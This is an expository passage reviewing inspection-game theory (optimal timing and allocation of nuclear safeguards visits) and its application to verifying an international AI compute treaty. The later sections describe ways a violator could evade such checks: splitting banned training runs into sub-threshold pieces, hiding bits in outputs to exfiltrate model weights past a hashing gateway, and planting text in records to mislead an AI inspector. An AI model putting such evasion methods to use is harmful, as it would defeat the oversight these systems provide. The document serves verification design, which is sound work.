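In a second example, Bevill and colleagues consider four strata of plutonium. The inspector has at least a 90.8% chance of detecting the theft of a significant quantity from any one stratum, but only an 84.6% chance if the state divides the theft among them in the way least likely to be detected. The state's chance of escaping detection rises from about 9% to 15%. Splitting the theft doesn't ruin the inspector's plan in either example, but both show that meeting a detection target in every stratum does not guarantee meeting it for the whole plant. Bevill and colleagues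 note that a state could also combine material from several plants or sites.

Finding the worst split is difficult because the detection probability jumps whenever the state has to open another cylinder. A search that proceeds only by small improvements can stop at a split that is not the worst. Bevill and colleagues therefore divide each possible theft into small steps and try every combination, which takes 810,000 evaluations for the enrichment plant. A faster method combines two strata at a time and discards a split if another yields at least as much material at no greater risk. It found the same answer in less than 0.3 seconds, while the full search took 15 seconds.

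Both methods can overstate the inspector's chance of detecting a diversion, since the worst split may lie between two steps. In the plutonium example, the calculated detection probability fell from 90.8% to 84.6% as the steps became finer. Bevill and colleagues suggest that, with better calculations, inspectors could move some measurements from one stratum to another to raise the overall detection probability. They also suggest choosing sample sizes to meet an overall target from the start.

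### Several independent states

The allocation rule assumes that one government compares all the sites. Suppose instead that A, B and C belong to three different states, each deciding for itself, and that the penalty is still 5. Deterring all three still takes 1.33 visits on average, since each state has the same threshold as its site had before. But with only one visit, the earlier plan deters none of them. State A faces a detection probability of 0.6 when deterrence requires 0.67, state B faces 0.4 when it requires 0.5, and state C faces no chance of detection.

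The inspector would do better to deter two of them. It could deter A and C with 0.83 visits, or B and C with 0.67, but deterring A and B would take 1.17, which is more than it has. Site C, which rightly got no visits when one state owned everything, is in both feasible plans because deterring a violation there takes the fewest visits. When effort is short, an inspector facing a single state should make that state's best option as poor as possible, whereas one facing several states has to choose which to deter.

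The inspector also has to commit to such a plan. With A and C deterred, an inspector free to change the plan would be tempted to send every visit to B, the only violator, and A and C would then violate as well.

Avenhaus and Kilgour study two independent inspectees and an inspector whose visits can miss violations. For each inspectee, a detection function gives the probability of detecting a violation with a given amount of effort. The inspector should spread its effort over both inspectees if the function is concave, meaning that each additional day of inspection raises this probability by less than the day before. If the function is convex, so that each additional day raises the probability by more, the inspector should choose one inspectee at random and devote all its effort to that one.

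Suppose the inspector has ten days for two identical states. In the first row of the table, each day has an independent 10% chance of revealing a violation. In the second, the detection probability grows with the square of the number of days, as it might if the results were of little use until inspectors had checked most of the plant.

| Detection function | After 5 days | After 10 days | Overall, 5 days in each state | Overall, 10 days in one state drawn by lot |
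|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each day adds less | 41% | 65% | 41% | 33% |
| Each day adds more | 25% | 100% | 25% | 50% |

If both states have a deterrence threshold of 40%, the right division deters both of them and the wrong one deters neither.

Many real inspections probably combine the two shapes. Suppose a team needs two days to set up its equipment, and each later day has a 10% chance of revealing a violation. With 40 days for ten states, spending four days in each state would give a detection probability of 19%. Choosing states at random and spending eight days in each of five would give 23%, while spending 20 days in each of two would give 17%. The best plan here uses visits long enough to justify the set-up time, but not so long that the last days add little.

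Avenhaus and Kilgour conclude that fixing the distribution of effort in advance can waste a lot of it. A rule giving every state the same number of inspection days would cut the detection probability in the second row of the table from 50% to 25%. A lottery that gives both states the same chance of a long visit would treat them equally without this loss. The state that received the visit might still complain, which is a good reason to agree on the lottery beforehand.

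Few models go beyond two inspectees. *An inspection game with multiple inspectees* (2007) extends the approach to several countries, each pursuing its own interest, while the inspector assigns staff to individual facilities. In *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015), Kolokoltsov and Yang drop the assumption that inspectees are independent and let each one's payoff depend on how much crime the whole population commits. They solve the model for an infinitely large population and show that the solution is nearly an equilibrium for a large finite population of N inspectees, with an error proportional to 1/N.

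Such links between inspectees matter because a government may be more willing to break a treaty if it thinks its rivals are already doing so. Failing to deter a single state could then harm the inspector much more than one violation would. Kolokoltsov and Yang's approximation is less suited to a treaty that depends on a few powerful states, since each can noticeably change the overall level of violation.

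### Equal treatment or targeting by risk

In the example with three states, the inspector visits A four times as often as C because A has more to gain. If a treaty required equal visit probabilities, the inspector would have to visit every state with the 67% probability needed to deter A. This would take two visits instead of 1.33, or 50% more effort. If the inspector instead divided its 1.33 visits equally, each state would face a detection probability of 44%, and only C would comply.

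However, targeting depends on judgments about what each government wants and how much it fears detection. If the inspector wrongly believed that B had as little to gain as C, it would visit B with a probability of 17% instead of the 50% needed to deter it. Visiting every state with a probability of 67% would deter any state with a gain of up to 10, so the inspector would not have to judge each state's gain separately. States must also consent to inspections, and they may resent a system that openly rates some of them as more likely to cheat.

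In *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources*, Avenhaus and Canty (2011) look for a rational way to divide inspections among states, mainly under the NPT. They use a formal, quantitative method, citing the treaty's original emphasis on objectivity. They treat the states and the inspector as players in one game and focus on the conditions under which every state is deterred. Such a formula makes the political judgments explicit and applies the same reasoning to every state, though someone still has to make those judgments when supplying the gains and penalties.

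Actual rules can be much less systematic. The IAEA and Euratom, the European Union's own nuclear inspectorate, agreed on how many unannounced inspections the IAEA would make each year at stores for spent fuel. Avenhaus and Krieger (2010), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, reconstruct the rule behind the numbers. Each state gets the smallest number of inspections that gives every store at least a 20% chance of a visit. Germany had 16 stores and got four inspections, because three would have given each store a chance of at most 19%. Every other EU state without nuclear weapons had so few stores that one inspection was enough. Avenhaus and Krieger note that the agreement contains no justification for this rule.

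Giving each state one inspection deters states unequally. A state with five stores faces a 20% chance that the inspection goes to the store where it commits a violation, while a state with one store faces a 100% chance. If an inspection always detects a violation at the store visited, a 20% chance deters only a state whose penalty is at least four times its gain, whereas a 100% chance deters a state however large its gain.

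Avenhaus and Krieger would prefer to assume the same ratio of penalty to gain for every state and calculate the number of inspections from that. In the simple game used here, a ratio of 4 gives an average of 3.2 inspections a year for Germany's 16 stores, and one every five years for a state with a single store. The present rule gives that state one every year because it rounds up to a whole number. An inspectorate could avoid most of this rounding by drawing stores from a common European list, but some states would then go years without an unannounced visit to their stores.

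The inspector must also decide which of Germany's stores to visit and when. Avenhaus and Krieger consider choosing at random from all combinations of store and date, but point out that this ignores the state's incentives. Another option is to choose the stores at random and then plan the dates separately for each store. This treats the store operators as separate opponents, although the state is the party to the treaty.

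The remaining option is to analyse the whole game, with three possible dates at each store and at most two visits to any of them. Avenhaus and Krieger count 193,860 possible inspection plans and consider the game hardly solvable with standard techniques. That seems too pessimistic, because the stores in their model are identical, so the inspector can assign visits to them at random. This leaves the much smaller problem of how to group and time the visits.

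They do solve a smaller version with two stores and two inspections, in which the inspector wants to detect a violation as early as possible. One optimal plan is to choose one store at random and make both inspections there. The other store then receives no unannounced visit that year, even though the two stores are identical and were equally likely to be chosen.

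## Spreading inspections over time

An inspector who can make only a few visits a year has to decide when to make them, even if there is only one site. The operator sees each visit, so if it also knows how many the inspector can make, it can count them and wait until none are left.

Dresher's 1962 game describes this situation. The inspector has m visits to spread over n periods, such as four visits over 12 months, and the inspectee intends to violate at most once. In each period, both sides choose without knowing the other's choice, and the inspectee then learns whether there was a visit. A visit always reveals a violation in the same period but never an earlier one. This assumption suits violations that leave no trace and those that succeed quickly. Avenhaus and Krieger connect such models with the time a state needs to turn nuclear material into weapon parts, after which detection comes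 too late.

### Solving the game from the end

The inspectee gains 1 from an undetected violation, loses b from a detected one and gets 0 if it never violates. Let w(n, m) be the payoff it can expect when n periods and m visits remain. If no visits remain, the inspectee can violate safely, so w(n, 0) = 1. If there are at least as many visits as periods, the inspector can visit in every period, so the inspectee complies and w(n, m) = 0. Von Stengel treats every other case as a two-by-two game about the current period, in which some outcomes lead to the same game with one fewer period. The table shows the inspectee's payoffs.

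| | Inspectee waits | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| Visit | w(n − 1, m − 1) | −b |
| No visit | w(n − 1, m) | 1 |

If the inspector visits with probability p, the inspectee is indifferent between waiting and violating when

p × w(n − 1, m − 1) + (1 − p) × w(n − 1, m) = −pb + (1 − p).

Suppose there are two periods and one visit, b is 1, and the inspector uses the visit in the first period with probability p. If it does, an inspectee that waited can safely violate in the second period and gain 1. If the inspector saves the visit for the second period, an inspectee that waited gets 0. Waiting is therefore worth p, and violating at once is worth 1 − 2p. These are equal when p is 1/3, which makes the inspectee's expected payoff 1/3 as well. The inspector saves its visit two times out of three because using it early makes the second period safe for a violation.

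Von Stengel also solves the general case. With C(n, i) again standing for the number of ways to choose i things out of n, let

s(n, m) = C(n, 0)b^m + C(n, 1)b^(m−1) + … + C(n, m).

The inspector then visits in the current period with probability s(n − 1, m − 1)/s(n, m), and the inspectee's expected payoff is

w(n, m) = C(n − 1, m)/s(n, m).

For two periods and one visit, s(2, 1) is b + 2 = 3 and s(1, 0) is 1, so both quantities are again 1/3. For 12 months and four visits, the simplest case is b = 0, where detection stops the violation but brings no further penalty. Only the last term of the sum remains, so s(12, 4) is 495 and s(11, 3) is 165. The inspector visits in the first month with probability 165/495 = 1/3, and the inspectee's expected payoff is 330/495 = 2/3. Under this plan, the inspector is equally likely to visit in any set of four months.

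### A quota that runs out

While visits remain, the inspectee does equally well by violating or waiting. It can therefore get the same expected payoff by waiting for the fourth visit and violating afterwards, which carries no risk. If the fourth visit comes only in December, the inspectee complies all year and gets 0. So w(12, 4) is also the probability that the inspector runs out of visits before December.

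| Penalty b | Chance of a visit in January | Chance that visits run out before December | Inspectee's payoff if it cannot see visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 67% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 29% | 42% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 18% | 9.6% | 0 (complies) |
| 9 | 9.9% | 1.4% | 0 (complies) |

With a heavier penalty, a smaller risk is enough to make the inspectee hesitate, so the inspector can visit less often early in the year and keep more visits for the end. But w is above 0 whenever there are fewer visits than periods. Avenhaus and Krieger conclude that no plan in this game fully deters the inspectee, whatever the payoffs.

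How much this matters depends on the penalty and the number of visits. The inspectee finds a safe month in about one year in 70 with four visits and a penalty of nine times the gain, but in 69% of years with one visit and a penalty of four times the gain.

Always reserving a visit for December doesn't solve the problem, because the inspector would then have three visits for the other 11 months, and the inspectee would wait for the third. With a single visit, the best plan gives every month some chance of a visit and December the highest. If b is 4, the probability is 5/16 for December and 1/16 for each of the other months.

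Each visit raises the expected payoff of an inspectee that has been waiting. With four visits and b = 4, that payoff is 0.096 at the start of the year. A visit in January raises it to 0.19, because only three visits remain for the other 11 months, and a January without a visit lowers it to 0.07.

Commitment helps the inspector here too, but it can't remove the safe period. Von Stengel shows that an inspector who can commit should announce the same visit probabilities as before. The inspectee then complies as long as any visits remain and violates only if they run out. Without commitment, the inspectee also violates earlier with some probability. If the inspector loses 0.2 from a detected violation and 1 from an undetected one, commitment reduces its expected loss from 0.73 to 0.096 in the example with b = 4.

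Von Stengel finds that the best visit probabilities are the same however many violations the inspectee intends, provided that the penalty for each violation is proportional to what that violation would have gained. The inspector can therefore follow the plan without knowing whether the inspectee has already violated in a month without a visit. With 12 months, four visits and b = 0, an inspectee that violates every month until the inspector catches it succeeds 1.6 times on average.

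Imperfect visits are harder to analyse. With two periods, one visit and b = 4, the inspectee's expected payoff rises from 0.17 to 0.29 if the visit misses half of all violations. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that when there are several visits, an inspector who finds nothing on one of them can't tell whether the inspectee complied or the visit missed a violation.

### Hiding the visits or leaving their number open

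The inspectee can't count some kinds of checks. Avenhaus and Krieger mention instruments and remote surveillance, where the operator may not know when the inspector looks. If the inspector draws four months at random and checks them unseen, a violation in any month, including December, has a 33% chance of being detected. With b = 4 the deterrence threshold is 20%, so the inspectee complies. Three unseen checks would be enough, since they give a detection probability of 25%, while complete deterrence with visible visits would take 12. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) studies games of this kind with an exact number of inspections, missed violations and false alarms. It derives the conditions for deterrence both when the inspectee can use what it learns during the year and when it can't.

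An inspector who must visit the site can't hide the visits, but can keep their number uncertain. *Optimal Scheduling of Inspections* (Krieger and Avenhaus, 2018) compares two games that differ only in whether the exact number of inspections is fixed or only the average. Krieger and Avenhaus find that a fixed, known number has no deterrent effect, whereas fixing only the average can deter violations but may require more effort.

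Suppose the inspector visits each month with probability 21%, independently of past visits. This is just above the threshold for b = 4. The inspectee cannot use past visits to predict future ones, so no month is safe. The inspector makes about 2.5 visits a year on average, fewer than the fixed quota of four, but makes more than four in about 9% of years and none in about 6%. If the budget capped visits at four a year, the inspectee would be safe for the rest of the year after the fourth. An inspectorate that covers many sites can avoid such a cap more easily, because a busy year at one site will often coincide with a quiet year at another.

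A treaty could also set a minimum number of visits, an option that Krieger and Avenhaus list but do not analyse. A minimum would protect the inspector's budget from cuts. If the inspector sometimes exceeded the minimum, the inspectee could never be sure that a visit was the last.

### How long a violation goes undetected

In Dresher's game, the inspector either detects a violation in time or does not. Other models measure the delay between the start of a violation and its detection, which the inspector wants to keep short and the inspectee wants to prolong. In these models, a thorough check at the end of the year finds any violation, as the annual inventory check at a nuclear plant should, so interim inspections serve only to find it sooner.

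Diamond published the basic model in 1982 for machines that might fail at the worst possible moment. Both sides fix their plans at the start of the year, and the inspectee can't react to what it sees. Let the year run from 0 to 1, and suppose there is one interim inspection, at time t. A violation that starts at time s, before the inspection, lasts t − s. One that starts after the inspection lasts until the end of the year, a duration of 1 − s.

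The inspector wants to leave the inspectee without a favourite starting date. Suppose the inspectee postpones its start from s by a very short time h. Usually the inspection does not fall within that interval, and the violation simply becomes shorter by h. But if f is the probability density of the inspection date, there is a chance of about f(s) × h that the inspection does fall there. The inspectee has then just escaped it, and the violation lasts 1 − s instead of ending almost immediately. The loss and the expected gain cancel out when

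h = f(s) × h × (1 − s), which gives f(s) = 1/(1 − s).

The inspector therefore draws its date t with density 1/(1 − t). The total probability must be 1, which determines the last possible date, c. The area under the density from 0 to c is −ln(1 − c). This equals 1 when c = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, so the inspector never comes after about 19 August.

An inspectee that starts on that date can be caught only by the year-end check, 1/e of a year (about 4.4 months) later. By construction, every earlier start has the same expected delay, and a later start has a shorter one. The inspectee can also guarantee itself an average delay of 1/e of a year, by starting at once with probability 1/e and otherwise choosing a random date up to the same cut-off, so neither side can do better. To set the date of the visit, the inspector can draw a random number U between 0 and 1 and visit at time 1 − e^(−U). If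 U is 0.5, the visit falls on about 24 May.

Choosing the inspection date at random from the whole year, with every day equally likely, would work less well. A violation that started on 1 January would then last six months on average, which is no better than with a fixed midyear visit. Some visits would fall in the autumn, when they add little because the year-end check is already close.

Restricting the possible dates also increases the expected delay. Avenhaus and Krieger note that a time such as 2:17 on a Sunday morning is impractical for an inspection, and suggest using the nearest practicable date. If visits are possible only at the end of a month, the expected delay rises from 4.4 to about 4.7 months.

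The random plan shortens the average delay but not the longest one. With a fixed visit at midyear, no violation can go undetected for more than six months. With Diamond's plan, the visit comes after midyear 31% of the time, and a violation that started on 1 January would then go undetected for longer than that. An inspector who had to detect every violation within six months would prefer the fixed date. For AI, the length of a prohibited training run could set such a deadline.

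### When the inspectee can react to visits

Avenhaus, Canty and Krieger have worked out many variants of the timing problem. An important difference between them is whether the inspectee can wait for a visit and violate right after it. If it can, and visits never miss a violation, the inspector does best to space its visits evenly. The expected delay before detection is then 1/(k + 1) of the year for k visits.

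| Interim visits per year | Expected delay, inspectee plans in advance | Expected delay, inspectee can react |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 2.6 months | 4 months |
| 3 | 1.8 months | 3 months |

For large k, the delay in Diamond's model is close to 1/(2k + 2/3) of the year, so the inspector needs only about half as many visits if the inspectee can't react to them. Reducing the average delay to ten days, for instance, would take 18 visits instead of 36. The inspector draws all its dates from one random number. With two visits, the first falls in the first 42% of the year and the second between 42% and 79%, and an early first visit always means an early second one.

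These delays also determine whether the inspectee complies. The year-end check catches every violator, so the inspectee benefits from violating only if its gain before detection exceeds the penalty. Suppose a full year of undetected violation is worth 1, a shorter time is worth proportionally less, and the penalty is 0.3. The expected delay must then be less than 0.3 years to deter violation. Two visits are enough if the inspectee plans in advance, but three are needed if it can react.

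If the inspectee can react to inspections, the inspector loses nothing by announcing the dates. Randomizing them around the same averages doesn't shorten the expected delay, because the inspectee can always wait for a visit and start violating then. Avenhaus and Krieger contrast this result with the intuitive appeal of random inspections. They cite Sanborn, who weighed that appeal against the difficulty of carrying out such inspections and the burden they place on operators.

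The best inspection dates are earlier when visits can miss violations. If each of k visits misses a violation with probability β, the expected delay is 1/(1 + k(1 − β)) of the year. With one visit and β = 0.5, the inspector should come after four months instead of six. A violation that starts on 1 January then lasts four months half the time and 12 months half the time, or eight on average. One that starts right after the visit also lasts eight months.

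In Diamond's model, a single visit with β = 0.5 gives an expected delay of 7.3 months. Avenhaus and Krieger have only a conjecture for several imperfect visits in that model, though they consider the evidence for it strong.

The formula for visible visits lets an inspector trade the number of visits against their thoroughness. Avenhaus and Krieger consider a store of 100 items in which a violator has to falsify three, and they require an expected delay of at most 2.9 months. Three visits can't achieve this even with perfect detection, because the expected delay would be three months.

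| Visits per year | Highest acceptable β | Items checked per visit | Items checked per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.22 | 40 | 160 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 28 | 140 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 22 | 132 |
| 7 | 0.55 | 18 | 126 |

More frequent visits reduce the total number of checks, but each visit has a fixed cost, such as travel. Among these plans, four visits are cheapest if that fixed cost is more than 20 times the cost of checking one item, five if it is between eight and 20 times, and seven if it is less than six times.

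False alarms have little effect on the best inspection dates. In these models, a visit can produce a false alarm only if the violation has not yet started, so an inspectee that waits risks a false alarm. This makes starting immediately slightly more attractive, and the inspector responds by coming a little earlier. With one visit, β = 0.5 and α = 0.05, the best date is about one day earlier if the inspectee loses a tenth as much from a false alarm as it would gain from a year of undetected violation. Avenhaus and Krieger conclude that inspectors can ignore false alarms when planning dates, even though clearing them up causes trouble.

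The inspector can also choose each date only after the previous visit. At a single site with no false alarms, this leads to the same dates and the same expected delay as fixing the whole schedule at the start of the year. This is convenient for inspectorates, which would find it hard to reschedule after every visit.

### Unannounced inspections

In 2010, Avenhaus and Krieger described how the IAEA was replacing some scheduled interim inspections with unannounced ones at certain facilities. In the European Union, Euratom continued its regular inspections, and the unannounced visits were in addition to these. Interim visits rely on quick methods, such as checking seals or comparing equipment with the operator's declared design. Detailed measurement and accounting take place at the annual inventory check.

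The timing models use the same β whether or not the operator expects the visit, so they leave out the benefit of giving the operator no time to prepare. They therefore can't show whether announced dates would be good enough in practice.

If an inspectorate makes a known number of unannounced visits each year, the operator can count them and will know when none are left. The 4.4-month delay in Diamond's model is too optimistic for such visits, unless the operator has to fix the starting date of a violation long in advance. Euratom's regular inspections and the annual inventory check continue after the last unannounced visit, which makes any safe period less useful to a violator.

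The delay is longer with several facilities because each visit covers only one of them. In the 2020 monograph, Avenhaus and Krieger consider a state with N facilities that sees every visit and can start a violation at any facility. They find that the inspector should choose a facility at random for each visit, and that the expected delay is N/(N + k(1 − β)) of the year. The inspector can announce the dates of the visits but must keep secret which facility each one will cover. If there is only one visit and inspections at some facilities are more likely to miss a violation, the inspector should choose those facilities with higher probability.

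For the 16 German stores for spent fuel and their four unannounced visits a year, this formula gives an expected delay of 9.6 months, even if visits never miss anything. The best dates for the visits are surprisingly early, 5% of a year apart, with the last in mid-March. A violator with 16 stores to choose from will probably escape all four visits, so it has little reason to wait and tends to start in January. Later visits would find such a violation later and give the state more time to react to an early visit. After mid-March the stores would have no unannounced visits until the following year, but a violation that began then would last at most 9.6 months before the annual check.

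## Finding prohibited work inside declared data centers

Inspectors can sample for violations only after an agreement defines them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. The treaty would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP. Developers would have to report training runs above 10²² FLOP in advance and get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, but smaller runs would need no approval.

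The draft also requires states to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and to keep it in a facility that inspectors can visit. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, which makes a banned run on unregistered chips impractically slow. A registered data center with ten thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three days.

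Other agreements could prohibit different work. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) gives example limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a model. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* considers rules about what models do, such as allowing only approved models to run and forbidding their use for fraud.

### Buildings, chips and workload records

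At a nuclear plant, the items that an inspector samples are containers. For AI they could be buildings, chips or workload records.

Data centers are large and relatively few, but a visitor sees much the same racks whatever the chips are computing. Chips have serial numbers, so an inspector can compare a random sample with the register to check whether the state has moved some of them elsewhere. If 1,000 of 100,000 registered chips were missing, 230 checks would give a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. But this method would not detect chips that spend three days on a banned training run, because they never leave their racks. To detect the run, the inspector has to sample workload records, each of which logs one unit of the chips' computation.

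A violator can falsify these records by describing banned work as something permitted or by leaving it out. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore separate two tasks: checking that declared work is described accurately and follows the rules, and checking that no work is missing. They expect a violator to exploit whichever check is weaker.

Random sampling can't reveal work omitted from the records. To look for omissions, Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, as does *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). The method resembles material accountancy at a nuclear plant. The inspector adds up the chip time that the records explain and compares it with the total the chips had available. Sensors that measure power use can help estimate how hard the chips worked. The unexplained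 chip time must be too little for a violation.

That standard is demanding because the 10,000 chips in the example can perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, so an accounting error of 3% would be enough to hide a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Baker and colleagues aim to detect only larger violations, which use thousands of chips for several months, and warn that smaller ones could disappear in statistical noise. Even 2,000 chips working for two months would perform about four times the computation the draft treaty allows.

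### A log that the operator cannot change later

An inspector who copied the full log would obtain trade secrets and customers' data. Designs from 2026 let the operator keep the log and give the inspector only cryptographic hashes of it. A hash is a short number calculated from a piece of data. Anyone with the data can repeat the calculation, but finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible. The inspector can therefore tell later whether the operator has altered the log, without having read it.

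*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a design for a gateway that would produce these hashes. Network taps in the gateway intercept everything that enters or leaves the cluster, and physical monitoring has to ensure that no other connection exists. The gateway calculates a hash for each group of data packets and sends only the hashes to the inspector. An optical splitter, which divides the light in a glass fibre, gives the operator a copy of the same signal, so the operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

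The gateway also makes it harder for the operator to smuggle out results. It overwrites the parts of packets where the operator could hide a message, and forwards the packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing reveals little. Some of the new values have to be random. To generate these, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two, much as in the sealed draw for inspection dates.

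Later the inspector picks hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the data behind them. In Cankaya's design, this data goes into a small, isolated computing facility inside the operator's data center. The facility has at least three machines from different supply chains, so that the operator, the inspector and a third party each have one they trust. Every machine recalculates the hashes, repeats the declared computation and checks whether the work was permitted. A verdict can leave the facility only if the machines agree.

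The operator commits to its records before the inspector draws a sample, so it can't alter a record after learning that the inspector has picked it. Fuel plants make the same kind of commitment when they send operating data to an electronic mailbox.

However, the gateway monitors only data that crosses the edge of the cluster, and during training most data moves between chips inside it. Cankaya notes that monitoring training requires either a perimeter around the whole cluster or taps on its internal links, which carry far more data. The gateway makes the results of a hidden computation hard to export but, as Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't directly stop the computation. Restricting exports helps less if the operator can use a banned model inside the data center and send out only short answers.

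Permitted outputs can also carry hidden information. AI chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the work, so a repeated computation may not match the original exactly. If the inspector tolerates such mismatches, the operator can hide about 0.1 bits in each token (the word or word fragment a model produces at each step). Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could use this channel to export a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

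Repeating the computation exactly would close the channel, and Cankaya argues that this is feasible if the operator logs details such as how many requests the chips processed together. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a way to limit the channel instead. The inspector picks an output at random, and the operator must show that a permitted computation predicts it well. The better the prediction, the less other information the output can carry.

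### What inspectors could use now

Nobody has yet tested the gateway in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Some of the parts exist. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, and researchers have built equipment that removes hidden messages from packet headers at high speed.

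The harder task is to make the whole system withstand a government that wants to defeat it. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya suggests keeping the taps simple enough for both sides to inspect physically and leaving complicated checks to a separate cluster. Cankaya's system overview lists pieces that are still missing, including a hard-wired version of the header-cleaning equipment, cheap filters against signals sent through power lines, and a secure way to install and power the isolated facility.

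Baker and colleagues identify six layers of verification. Three depend on people (whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence) and could provide some assurance with little preparation. The other three are security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. States could probably circumvent these three until researchers make substantial progress on them. Scher and Thiergart likewise concluded in 2024 that most of the mechanisms they reviewed needed years of development, though giving inspectors more physical access could often make up for missing technology.

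Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty needs most are the least mature. One example is a tamper-resistant counter on each chip that records how many FLOP the chip has performed. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the counter and another four years to get it onto enough chips. As a fallback until then, the draft treaty requires operators to switch off any cluster whose activity inspectors can't verify.

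### How many records to check

If each record covers 10²² FLOP, the 10,000 chips fill 10,000 records in about 290 days, and a prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes up 100 of them. If checking a prohibited record always identifies it as prohibited, the sampling formula gives 228 checks for a 90% chance of detecting the run.

Smaller records would hardly change the number of checks. If each record covered 10²⁰ FLOP, the data center would have a million records, 10,000 of them prohibited, and the inspector would need 231 checks. But each check would take a hundredth of the computing time, so the inspector would repeat 0.02% of the site's work instead of 2.3%.

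The size of the data center matters much more. A site with 200,000 such chips could finish the banned run in three and a half hours. The run would fill only 100 of the 200,000 records that the site produces in 290 days, so the inspector would need 4,553 checks. If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, a banned run would fill half of the site's records, and four checks would be enough.

Cankaya gives similar figures for general use. If 1% of records are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding one, but if 0.1% are false, the chance is 26%. Cankaya also considers replacing the isolated facility with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about data without revealing the data. With current methods, one chip takes about 13 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters processed a request as declared. A hundred chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day.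 For a cluster of 200,000 chips, that many proofs would give a 95% chance of detecting false declarations if they made up 0.028% of the day's requests.

Such a proof establishes that a particular model did what the operator declared. Whether the agreement permits that work is a separate question.

### Why dual use makes records hard to judge

Suppose a check detects a prohibited record only 30% of the time, an illustrative figure because nobody has measured the real rate. The inspector then needs about 760 checks for a 90% chance of detecting at least one of the 100 prohibited records. If checks of permitted records also have a 1% false-alarm rate, each round of 760 checks produces seven or eight false alarms, even at a site with no prohibited records.

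A violating site produces just over two genuine alarms on top of these. The inspector can therefore detect 90% of violations only by investigating every alarm and correctly picking out the genuine ones. An inspector who could only count alarms might suspect a violation whenever there were 13 or more. That many occur by chance in about 5% of honest rounds, and the rule would detect only 19% of violations. Even if the inspector checked all 10,000 records and adjusted the threshold to match, counting alarms would detect only about 87%.

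If a check had less than a 2.3% chance of recognizing a prohibited record, an inspector who checked all 10,000 records would still have more than a 10% chance of missing all 100 prohibited ones, so no sample could give a 90% chance of detection.

The dual use of AI chips does not affect the selection probability, because an inspector can draw records without knowing their content, and a prohibited record is as likely to be drawn as any other. But dual use can make a drawn record hard to classify. A prohibited workload may consist of the same operations as a permitted one and differ only in its purpose or in what the operator did before and after it.

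Inspectors could expose crude lies by repeating the declared computation. If an operator labelled a training step as an answer to a customer, running the declared model on the declared request would not reproduce the recorded output. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might still fabricate results that pass when inspectors repeat only part of the computation, so inspectors would need further tests. But a careful violator would probably prefer prohibited work that it can describe truthfully in each individual record.

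It could, for example, split a banned run into 100 pieces of just under 10²² FLOP, each small enough to need no approval under the draft treaty, and train the same model further with each piece. Every record would show a permitted amount of training. The inspector would have to trace the model's history to recognize the violation. One rule Cankaya considers would make this possible by requiring developers to commit to every checkpoint, a saved copy of a model partway through training.

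Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its attempts at many tasks, creates a similar ambiguity. A record that covers only the attempts looks like ordinary inference, so the inspector has to find out whether the outputs were later used in training.

Rules about purpose are even harder to verify. Cankaya considers the use of an approved model for forbidden work the hardest violation to detect. For instance, a request to find weaknesses in software could come from its owner or from an attacker. Scher and colleagues also consider forbidden inference much harder to detect than the training of a new model, and give this as a reason to stop AI development before models can do dangerous research themselves.

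Inspectors could also try to classify work from outside measurements, such as power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that software using such signals has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody in those tests was trying to disguise the work. No published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use alone. Scher and Thiergart doubt that such methods would work well against a state.

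AI could do some of the judging. Cankaya describes a test in which a version of Anthropic's model Claude classified chip measurements as training or inference. An AI inspector could examine many more records than people could and need not reveal their contents to anyone. However, an operator could plant text in its records to mislead the inspector, and would have plenty of time to practise on a copy of the AI.

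Another approach is to make banned work technically difficult, so that verification depends less on recognizing it. Chips training a large model together must exchange far more data than chips running a model to answer questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and outside links only fast enough for text. These limits would hinder training across groups, but one group could still train a model on its own. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, 128 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 226 days. Better methods for training over slow links would weaken the limits further, which is one reason the draft treaty restricts research on such methods.

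### When an anomaly could be a malfunction

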